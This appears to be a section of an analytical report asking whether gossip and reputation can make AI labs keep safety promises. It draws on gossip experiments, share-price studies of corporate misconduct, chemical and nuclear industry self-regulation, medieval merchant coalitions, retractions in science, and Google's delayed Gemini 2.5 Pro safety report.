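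### Gossip compared with seeing the record

Theorists have mostly treated hearing a report about someone as equivalent to watching them. Giardini and colleagues argue in their review that it is still unclear how much weight people give to gossip, direct observation and their own dealings with a person.

*Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) provides the most direct evidence. In the experiment, 132 biology students played a version of the donation game in which a donor could give up €1.25 so that someone else received €2.00. After six rounds, students looked at other players' complete records and wrote comments of up to 50 characters about them. Each student then decided three times whether to help the same person, without knowing it was the same person. They saw the person's record for one decision, a single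 comment for another, and three comments by different writers for another.

The lines that the researchers fitted to these decisions imply the following rates of helping.

| Times the recipient had helped, out of six | Donor sees the record | Donor sees one comment | Donor sees three comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 6 | 80% | 75% | 84% |

The fitted lines from this experiment suggest that gossip didn't make the students more generous overall, but helped them direct their generosity better. Compared with donors who observed past behaviour directly, those who saw one comment helped less at every level of the recipient's past generosity. Donors who saw three comments helped more only when the recipient had a perfect record, and they were much harder on people who had rarely helped. Testori and colleagues instead summarise the experiment as showing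 that gossip increased cooperation compared with direct observation.

Sommerfeld and colleagues report that a recipient's past behaviour explained 98% of the variation in donors' responses when donors saw three comments, compared with 46% when they saw the record. These percentages describe how closely six group averages fell along a line, so they don't show how accurately anyone could predict an individual donor's choice. The sample was also small enough that the response to the record was not statistically distinguishable from no response.

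An earlier experiment by Sommerfeld's group, published in 2007, had the opposite result. Students who read gossip helped generous people less often, and ungenerous people more often, than students who saw what those people had done. The 2008 paper suggests that readers in the earlier experiment may have moved their responses towards the middle because they knew a comment might rest on partial information. Some writers in that experiment had seen only two of a person's six decisions, whereas every writer in the 2008 experiment had seen all of a person's decisions.

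Researchers who talk about AI labs usually have only partial knowledge, like the writers in the 2007 experiment. Someone who has seen two of a lab's decisions cannot convey its full record, and a sensible listener will discount the report. Neither experiment tested several comments from writers with partial knowledge, the case Sommerfeld and colleagues thought was probably closest to ordinary life. Testori and colleagues studied that case only with simulated agents, and found that self-serving gossip lowered cooperation among them.

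### Lies, exaggeration and misdirected messages

Sommerfeld's writers had no reason to lie. In *Will Any Gossip Do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2017) let players lie and, separately, introduced errors themselves. Their 288 participants played 15 rounds of a trust game in networks of 12. Half were investors, who received 10 tokens a round and could send any number to a randomly chosen agent. The researchers multiplied this money by three or six, depending on the agent, who then decided how much to return. The networks differed in what investors learned about an agent's previous round.

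| What the investor learned | Investors' trust in the last five rounds | How much agents returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Least |
| An accurate summary from the computer | Higher | About twice as large a share |
| A message from the agent's last investor | As high as with accurate summaries | About twice as large a share |
| A message with a 50% chance of describing a different agent | Not reliably different from learning nothing | More than with no messages, less than with ordinary gossip |

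Across the networks that used ordinary messages, about 20% of the messages contained at least one false statement, and 53% of investors sent at least one such message. In the networks with accurate summaries, investors wrote messages only to the experimenter, and these contained about a third as many errors. Most of the false statements in the ordinary messages were therefore probably not typing mistakes.

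Among investors who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated an agent's bad behaviour to punish the agent, and 26% said they had exaggerated good behaviour as a reward. When an agent returned no more than a tenth of the money, 31% of messages made the agent's behaviour look worse than it was, compared with 10% to 15% for agents who returned more.

These lies did little damage because they were mostly right about whether an agent could be trusted. An investor who hears that a selfish agent returned nothing, when the agent returned a tenth, still learns to stay away. Misdirected messages don't track the agent's behaviour in this way. Investors did allow for possible lies. Good reports from the computer raised their trust about two and a half times as much as good reports from other players. Agents behaved equally well in both cases, perhaps because they didn't realise that investors were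 discounting the players' messages.

Fonseca and Peters say in their abstract that even highly inaccurate gossip produced more trust than no communication. Their results support this for agents, who returned a larger share, but not for investors, who trusted no more than they did without communication. The error rate probably matters. In Fehr and Sutter's draft, gossip still raised earnings when 20% of delivered messages were about the wrong person, although by less than usual.

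A rumour that blames one AI company for another's failure could therefore harm the reputation system more than an exaggerated complaint about the right company. But exaggeration is riskier outside the experiment, because companies can respond to it. The agents never saw what investors wrote about them, whereas an AI company can publicly correct a false detail in a critic's story, and readers may then dismiss the part that was true.

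Critics of labs also sometimes work for competitors. *Corrigendum* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020), a corrected version of the article *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, tested how rivalry affects gossip in a 20-round trust game with 320 participants. The researchers divided the investors in each network into a red group and a blue group. In half the networks, each member of the group that earned more in total received a bonus of five Australian dollars. In the other half, everyone received the same bonus.

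Under competition, 43% of messages to the opposing side were lies, compared with 20% of messages to investors' own side. Without competition, the rate was about 20% for messages to either side.

Under competition, investors relied less on gossip from rivals, but also less on gossip from teammates, who had not become less honest. Without competition, hearing that an agent had returned half the money rather than none led investors to send 5.2 more tokens. With competition, the same report led them to send 3.4 more tokens if it came from a teammate and 1.7 more if it came from a rival.

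Average trust did not fall noticeably. Peters and Fonseca found that agents returned 34% of the money under competition and 37% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the agents did not know that investors were competing. A lab's managers know which critics work for rivals, and they might expect the public to ignore accurate accusations from those critics. Agents who knew about the competition might likewise have kept more of the money.

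Peters and Fonseca also separated lies that exaggerated an agent's behaviour from lies that reversed it. Good agents earned about as much after exaggerated praise as after a true report, and bad agents earned less after exaggerated criticism than after the truth. Lies that reversed their behaviour helped bad agents and hurt good ones. The correction removed 40 lies that were too ambiguous to classify, and the pattern held.

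Speakers can lie about their source as well as about the target. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 160 students could begin a message with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that". The contents were false in 39% of the "Someone told me that" messages and 22% of the "I know that" messages. Attributing a story to an unnamed person protects a liar from blame. But between 14% and 18% of the "I know that" messages, depending on the treatment, came from people who had never played with the person they described.

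An obvious defence is to ask somebody else. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) tested this with 234 students who played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. From the sixth round, players could send a happy, neutral or sad face to describe another player, and they rated one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Their pay also depended on how their average rating compared with those of five rivals, which gave them a reason to spread bad reports about them.

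In some sessions, a player who received a report could ask for a second one about the same person. In others, the receiver could send gossip back to the sender, which the researchers hoped would create a bond between them. Neither feature sustained cooperation. Across all sessions, cooperation rose from 39% to 52% when gossip began, but fell to 30% by the last round. It averaged 31% when players could ask for a second report, 40% when they could send gossip back and 42% when they could do neither.

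Cross-checking did reduce negative gossip about rivals when ratings had little effect on pay, but not when they had a large effect. Samu and Takács ran only two sessions of each combination, so the differences in cooperation are uncertain. The checks were also weak, because players who asked for a second report received only another face, with no account of what had happened and no way to verify the report. A journalist who asks a second person about a lab can get a stronger check by also asking how that person knows.

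The higher stakes also raised cooperation, which averaged 44% when ratings mattered a lot for pay and 32% when they mattered little. People had a reason to earn a good reputation as well as to damage a rival's.

### Agreement and evidence

In Sommerfeld's 2007 experiment, donors were more likely to give after reading a compliment about the recipient and less likely after reading an insult, according to MindBlog's *Facts are no match for gossip* (2007). The group's 2008 paper adds that gossip influenced people even when they had hard facts about the other person.

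Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that people don't want to stand out from their group, or find it easier to adopt someone else's judgement than to form their own. In the evolutionary models, going along with others could also protect a player's reputation.

The best-known demonstration of such pressure comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments in the 1950s did not involve gossip. He asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had agreed aloud on an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often if even one actor gave the right answer. A lab's safety record is harder to judge than the length of a line, so researchers have more reason to defer to their colleagues and less chance of noticing when their colleagues are wrong.

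Warning people that a claim is uncertain may do little to reduce its influence. PsyPost's *People are strongly influenced by gossip even when it is explicitly untrustworthy* describes two experiments in which a total of 56 German participants looked at photographs of strangers and heard statements such as "He bullied his apprentice" or "He allegedly bullied his apprentice". Negative and positive statements strongly affected their judgements of the strangers, whether or not the wording marked the information as doubtful. A researcher who says that a lab "reportedly" skipped a test may leave much the same impression as one who says that it did.

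Conflicting reports do affect how people act. In another part of their 2008 experiment, Sommerfeld and colleagues showed donors mixtures of positive and negative comments taken from an earlier study. Donors helped 71% of the time after two positive comments and one negative, 47% after one of each, and 32% after one positive and two negative. The researchers concluded that a false comment has little effect as long as accurate ones outnumber it. This is reassuring only if the commenters formed their views independently.

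Unanimous criticism had a less predictable effect. When all three comments were negative, donors still helped about half the time, though this rate varied widely between groups. Some donors may have doubted that anyone could be that bad. But few donors saw three negative comments, and those comments came from other players rather than from the researchers' stock of comments. The results are therefore only loosely comparable with those for the mixed sets.

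Ten people repeating one source provide only one observation. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that Tarn skipped its outside safety test. An engineer at Tarn then says that it did. When the test was skipped, engineers in this position report it 80% of the time. They also wrongly report a skipped test 20% of the time when it took place, because they misread a schedule or misheard a colleague.

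In 100 such cases, Tarn would skip the test in 20, and the engineer would report this in 16. Tarn would run the test in the other 80, and the engineer would wrongly report a skipped test in 16 of them. The engineer would therefore report a skipped test in 32 cases and be right in 16, so the researcher should now think there is a 50% chance that Tarn skipped the test.

If nine other people repeat the engineer's story to the researcher without checking it, the researcher has heard it from ten people. The chance is still 50%, because if the engineer is wrong, so are the other nine. The table shows how the chance changes with the number of engineers who found out for themselves.

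| People who tell the researcher | Engineers who found out separately | Chance that Tarn skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | More than 99.999% |

A researcher who mistakes ten repetitions for ten witnesses will therefore be nearly certain of a claim that has only an even chance of being true. The calculation also assumes that the engineers make their mistakes independently. If two engineers relied on the same misleading email, their reports provide less evidence than two independent reports would.

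Repetition can be some evidence that a story is true if the people passing it on are selective. If a careful colleague usually checks such stories and drops the bad ones, hearing it from that colleague is a further reason to believe it. But listeners rarely know who checked, and if they ask where the story came from, a speaker who is protecting an engineer's job has good reason not to answer.

Ten people who read the same document separately are a different case, because each forms their own interpretation. Sommerfeld's three commenters all saw the same six decisions, so together they knew no more facts than one of them did, but their three separate interpretations may be why donors who read all three aimed their help so well. Ten researchers who read Tarn's system card separately can correct each other's misreadings, but they can't discover from the card that Tarn never ran a test it describes.

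### Gossip in daily life

Players in laboratory games gossip about the one thing they can observe. To study a wider range of gossip, Dores Cruz and colleagues texted their Dutch participants four times a day, at varying times, and asked about the most recent gossip they had sent or received. Asking soon after the event reduces the errors people make when recalling a whole week's conversations.

About 61% of the reports had some bearing on the target's trustworthiness, and similar shares concerned warmth, competence and dominance. Only 15% described someone breaking a social norm or rule, so the experiments concentrate on a kind of gossip that is fairly uncommon in daily life. If researchers' conversations are similar, most of what they say about a lab will be about things like how good its models are or what its managers are like, and only a small part will be about broken promises.

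Participants believed nearly all the gossip they received, rating its truth at 6.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7 and calling 63% of it definitely true. They were only very slightly more sceptical when the sender's interests conflicted with the target's or with their own. In Peters and Fonseca's experiment, by contrast, investors gave a rival's message about half the weight of a teammate's. Those investors had a bonus at stake and could easily see who was a rival. In ordinary conversation, a speaker's motives are harder to see, and most gossip comes from people the listener values.

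Listeners may have been right to believe most of what their friends told them, since three-quarters of the reports involved first-hand experience and most conversations took place face to face between two people. But nobody checked the stories, so the study cannot show how often the listeners' confidence was justified. First-hand reports probably make up a smaller share of talk about AI labs, because few of the people who discuss a lab have worked there.

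When gossip improved a listener's opinion of someone, the listener reported a stronger intention to help that person and a weaker intention to avoid them. Dores Cruz and colleagues did not check whether listeners acted on these intentions. A researcher who hears a damning story about a lab may sincerely intend to turn down its next job offer but later accept it.

### Why companies might respond differently

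The experiments offer little direct evidence about companies because the players had little money at stake. Feinberg's players could earn roughly $2 to $12 on top of a $5 fee, and a player who kept all ten points in a round gave up a small gain in reputation for a few cents. Tarn stood to make $40 million by skipping its test, and the people who would have to punish it might give up salaries or research careers. We can't tell from these games whether larger sums would make both sides take reputation more seriously or make them less willing to act on their principles.

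The experiments were also short. Wu's public goods game lasted four rounds, Peters and Fonseca's trust game lasted 20, and many sessions took about an hour. Players learned the result of each choice almost at once, whereas a lab's broken promise may stay hidden for years. By the time it is discovered, the model may be obsolete and the managers who made the decision may have left.

In nearly all of these games, the target was a single person who made the choice, felt any embarrassment and bore the loss. Feinberg and colleagues cite research in which social exclusion produced brain responses similar to those of physical pain. A company has no such response, although its managers and staff may. The person who decides to skip a test may collect a bonus for an early launch, while recruiters, shareholders and the next chief executive deal with the damaged reputation. But a company's staff can object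 before it acts, whereas an anonymous student at a computer has no colleagues to object.

The experimenters also did most of the work that AI researchers would have to do themselves. They showed players exactly what their partners had done, reduced good behaviour to a number, and delivered each message to someone about to meet the target. Feinberg's voters could exclude a player by pressing a button, and investors in the trust games could avoid an agent by keeping their money. Customers who want to drop a lab, however, may need its model for their own products, and they have to give up something they value before the lab loses anything. Players also couldn't be sued for writing a note or have it held against them at a job interview.

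## What reputation has done to firms and professions elsewhere

A listed company's share price usually falls when news emerges that it has broken the law. Part of the fall reflects the fine investors expect. Economists treat much of the rest as lost reputation, meaning that investors expect the company to lose customers or have to accept worse terms because people trust it less. Share prices therefore give a rough measure of reputational losses at real companies, which the laboratory games could not provide.

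### Separating lost reputation from fines

Economists call the method an event study. They first look at how a company's shares usually move with the market, and use this to predict how they would have moved without the news. The gap between the actual and predicted return is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

Here R is the return on the company's shares, Rm is the return on the market, and α and β describe the usual relationship between the two. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over the days around the announcement, convert the total into money, and subtract any fine and compensation.

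Suppose a hypothetical bank is worth £1 billion. Its shares fall 3% in the three days around the announcement of a fine, when the market's movements predicted a fall of 1%. The abnormal loss is 2%, or £20 million. If the bank pays a £2 million fine and £3 million to its customers, the remaining £15 million is the estimate of lost reputation.

That remainder can also reflect investors expecting lawsuits or realising that a profitable practice has to stop. In the United States, news of a case often emerges gradually over several years, so it is also hard to know which falls in the share price to count.

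Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided some of these problems by studying the United Kingdom between January 2001 and January 2011. At the time, British financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had finished it, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholders there also rarely sue. Of 341 enforcement cases, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. From these, the researchers dropped cases where news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else could have moved the share price, which left 40.

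| Cases (averages, as a share of company value) | Abnormal change in share value | Fine | Compensation | Change left after subtracting both payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |
| The 26 that harmed customers or investors | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| The 14 that harmed third parties | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | +0.43% |

Across all the cases, the estimated reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. The size of the payment did not predict the size of the reputational loss. Armour and colleagues also found that companies that had clearly made money from their misconduct, for example by selling customers unsuitable products, did not lose more than companies that had merely been careless. They should have lost more if investors were simply pricing in the end of a profitable practice.

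### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The average covers two groups with very different losses. Companies that had wronged their own customers or investors lost 2.31% of their value through damage to their reputations. Companies that had harmed third parties, meaning people who did not deal with them, had no detectable reputational loss. The second group included banks with weak controls against money laundering and firms that had tried to move the price of other companies' shares.

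This makes sense if reputation is a prediction about how a company will treat the people it deals with. Customers have reason to worry when they hear that a bank misled other customers. If they hear instead that it failed to stop a criminal from laundering money, they may disapprove but can still expect honest service.

With only 14 third-party cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the reported statistics are compatible with a true loss of 1.5% or a gain. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant. A similar pattern remained when Armour and colleagues added back cases they had excluded, although the average loss shrank in the largest sample.

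Research on pollution, which mostly harms strangers, suggests the same. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost significant share value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when it reported formal charges. After the researchers allowed for legal costs and excluded cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share they could not distinguish from zero.

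Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also applied the method to newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average, even though public interest in companies' environmental records had grown. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check.

Fraud against investors is very different. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that had published false accounts. Part of the fall in these companies' value corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, and part reflected legal penalties. The researchers attributed the rest, two-thirds of the total, to lost reputation. This reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

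Most people endangered by unsafe AI are third parties. If someone uses a lab's model to attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, the victims may never have paid the lab. Other failures do harm customers, such as when an AI agent deletes a company's files or leaks its data. Reputation should therefore push labs harder to make their products reliable and private than to prevent disasters that harm third parties. A lab could deserve an excellent reputation among its customers and still take large risks with everyone else.

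A broken safety promise complicates this, because a lab makes the promise to its customers, investors and recruits as well as to the public. If Tarn, the invented lab, lied about its outside safety test, a customer might reasonably wonder whether it also lies about how it stores data. The British cases give this argument little support, since investors did not mark down the shares of banks that had neglected their duties on money laundering. But the cases are a weak test of the argument, because half of the 14 third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which broke a technical rule rather than a well-known public promise.

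Labs also depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, some of whom chose their employer because of its position on safety. These researchers may leave if their lab endangers other people, even if they face no special danger themselves. The lab would then suffer a loss for harming third parties. Few bank employees join to prevent money laundering, so the share-price studies provide little evidence of how strong this effect could be.

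Legal penalties matter more where reputation has little effect. In a VoxEU column about their results, the same economists argued that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties. The fines California can impose on AI developers are small by that standard.

### Responsible Care

An industry can also try to protect its reputation collectively. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the standing of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body with about 180 members, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

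*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. Members agreed to six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices rather than specific results. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for instance, but could choose its own target. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, with no requirement for an outside check.

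The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so at the time of the study. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment, which it considered its most effective tool. At regular meetings, executives from leading companies could press the laggards to improve.

To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the emissions expected for its size and line of business.

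Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. A stricter analysis, which relied on the few companies that joined or left later, found no significant difference. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress. But members were improving no faster than before the programme, while the rest of the industry had sped up.

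One difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the most stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, they might have improved slowly in any programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect the plant being studied. For example, political pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join without changing what its Louisiana plant emits. The researchers could then estimate the effect of membership on the Louisiana plant.

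The researchers found no reduction in pollution at member plants relative to similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. The method assumes that a company that cleans up one plant doesn't use what it learns there to clean up its others. The researchers tested this assumption and found no reason to abandon it.

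The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

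Accidents and pollution may differ because of who gets hurt. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, so managers have good reason to use safety advice from their peers. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, a club of labs might quickly share ways to stop models from damaging customers' systems, but make less progress on risks mainly to outsiders.

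From 2005, the programme required members to obtain third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that hiring an auditor makes an AI lab safer.

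The programme may have helped the industry's reputation more than its conduct. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one US chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. The fall in accidents might partly justify this trust, but the pollution record doesn't. The joint testing body that some labs' leaders have discussed could likewise make the public less suspicious of every lab that joins, including the careless ones.

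### Peer review at nuclear plants

US nuclear operators created a much stricter system. In 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees captured this in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

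INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. By 2010, a typical team had about 20 people and spent two weeks on site. INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and revealed the grades to the chief executives of all the operators in a private room. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

Here, reputation works among people who know the subject and one another. They also have better evidence than AI researchers usually do, because the inspectors have seen the plant. But the public does not see the grades, so the system depends on whether the executives care about one another's opinion, or whether someone can act on the information.

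Leaders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) testified in 2010 to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They said that in its first 15 years, INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. The industry's collective insurer also considers INPO's grade for a plant when it sets premiums.

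INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases led the NRC to order a shutdown. The best-known confrontation was at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO had complained for years about serious safety problems, including staff who slept on the job. Its criticism was not enough until the NRC shut the plant in 1987, cutting off its income. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

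Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that automatic shutdowns at the typical US reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These are large improvements, but there was no comparable group of US reactors outside INPO. The NRC was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

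The table sets the two programmes beside the leading AI labs.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Leading AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks performance | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Mostly the lab, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who learns the results | The trade association | Other chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the NRC | Readers of whatever the lab publishes |
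| What a poor performer faces | Embarrassment and offers of help | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible closure | Criticism, possible loss of staff or business, and limited fines |
| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited by regulation | Intense |

King and Lenox cite Rees's phrase for the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders with the power to punish. They call this a hypothesis, since it rests on a comparison of two cases that differ in other ways. There were fewer nuclear operators, and regulation limited the competition between them, so one company lost little by helping another. INPO and its regulator also remain close. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of nuclear safety that the United States must submit under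 an international convention.

The labs are few, like the nuclear operators, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But a lab that slows down to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a rival the same month. Labs that tried to punish one another could also violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. King and Lenox give the antitrust risk as one reason the chemical association had so little power over its members.

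### Merchants without a regulator

Economists often cite the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, as evidence that reputation can work without a state behind it. The traders relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could easily steal some of the money and blame low prices. Many of the traders' letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue.

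In articles published in 1989 and 1993, the economist Avner Greif used these letters to argue that the traders formed a coalition. They hired agents from within the group, wrote to one another about how agents behaved, and collectively refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

An example with invented numbers shows why the group mattered. Suppose an agent in Sicily can steal 100 dinars from a merchant and expects to earn 30 dinars from each merchant's future business. If only the victim stops hiring him, he loses 30 dinars and is still 70 better off. If five merchants stop hiring him, he loses 150, so he would have done better to stay honest.

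Greif also explained why the other four merchants would give up a useful agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future income to protect, so he has more reason to steal from the one merchant who does hire him. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest. Tarn's customers have no such reason to leave over a skipped safety test, unless they think it shows that Tarn will cheat them too.

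In one of Greif's examples, from around 1055, traders heard that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They reread the documents behind Greif's examples and concluded that none of them showed a coalition existed. They argued that the traders did business with outsiders and used the courts to enforce agreements. Greif replied that many of the legal cases they cited did not involve long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal part in disputes with overseas agents.

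Both sides accept that the traders cared about their reputations and passed on news about one another. They disagree about whether the whole group punished anyone who cheated, and whether that threat could enforce agreements without the courts. The letters may never settle this, because they are an incomplete record and can't show how many agents stayed honest for fear of a boycott and how many for fear of a judge. The case is therefore good evidence that merchants found talk useful, but it only weakly supports the claim that talk can replace formal enforcement.

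Like the Maghribi traders, AI researchers exchange news across borders about people and companies they may later work with. But a merchant robbed by his agent had a direct interest in complaining and could usually find another agent, whereas the public can't hire another lab to run the test that Tarn skipped.

### Retractions in science

Many researchers at AI labs trained as scientists, and science has its own penalty for work that turns out to be false. A journal can retract a paper, or publicly withdraw it. To measure how much a scientist's standing suffers after a retraction, researchers usually compare citations to the author's earlier papers with citations to similar papers by other people. Those earlier papers are still valid as far as anyone knows, so a drop in their citations suggests that readers have lost trust in the author.

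Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) measured how retractions affect citations to an author's earlier papers, using the Web of Science, a large citation database that covers many sciences. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to comparison papers, but there was no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves. Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017) followed nearly 400 US biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted, along with a larger comparison group, and found that citations to the researchers' earlier work dropped by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more citations than less prominent ones if the retraction was for misconduct, but not if it was for an honest mistake.

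These results suggest that scientists distinguish between mistakes and deceit, so a lab that promptly admits a failed safeguard might keep more trust than one that waits for a journalist to discover it. But people who report their own errors probably differ from those who don't. They may be more careful in general or have made less serious mistakes, and this, rather than the confession, might explain part of their lighter penalty.

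The penalty can also harm the wrong people. In a 2019 study of retracted team papers, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues found that eminent authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while their less eminent co-authors lost many, especially when they had worked with someone famous. Readers apparently assumed that the junior author was to blame. Azoulay's result for misconduct differs because it compares the losses of eminent and ordinary scientists across cases, whereas Jin's team compared co-authors on the same paper.

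A scandal can hurt even people who had no part in it. Katrin Hussinger and Maikel Pellens (2019) studied uninvolved scientists who had once collaborated with someone later found guilty of misconduct. After the scandal, these scientists received 8% to 9% fewer citations than a comparison group. Hussinger and Pellens pointed out that this could discourage scientists from reporting a colleague. Similarly, if an engineer at Tarn exposes the skipped test, other employers might associate the engineer with Tarn's failure.

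Shahan Ali Memon and colleagues (2025) linked a database of retractions to publication records and found that authors often stopped publishing around the time of a retraction, particularly if they were inexperienced or the case attracted a lot of attention. Those who carried on formed more collaborations than similar scientists without a retraction. Some of those who left may have been planning to anyway, but the pattern, like the evidence on teams, suggests that scientists with established reputations are better able to survive a scandal.

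Scientists who punish a discredited author are also protecting themselves. A researcher who builds on a false result can waste years, so other scientists are in much the same position as the customers in the share-price studies. They can also punish the author easily, because citing a different paper takes almost no effort, whereas boycotting a large AI lab can require a researcher to give up a great deal.

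A retraction notice also gives everyone the same starting point, because it names the paper, carries a date and comes from a journal that has usually looked into the problem. Nobody has a journal's authority to retract a system card. If a lab's account of its tests turns out to be false, the lab itself can correct the document, and critics must show what was wrong with the original before they can ask anyone to hold it against the lab.

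## Promises to publish safety tests

When a lab fails to publish something it promised, anyone can notice and point it out at little risk. The first two of the five steps, observation and reporting, are therefore almost certain to happen. If informal reputation networks cannot make a lab publish a promised report, they will probably do worse with promises that are harder to check.

In 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included reporting publicly on their new models and the safety evaluations they had run. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google and xAI, made a vaguer promise to be transparent with outsiders. By 2025, most leading labs were releasing a system card with each major model.

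### A late report and a missing one

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and complained that Google had broken its word to the US government. On April 9, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) brought the complaint to a business audience. Google published a card on April 16, about three weeks after the launch.

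The card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and said its lateness was worrying. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported similar complaints from other experts. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and the company promised a fuller technical report, which came out in late June, three months after the launch. In August, according to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers still accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

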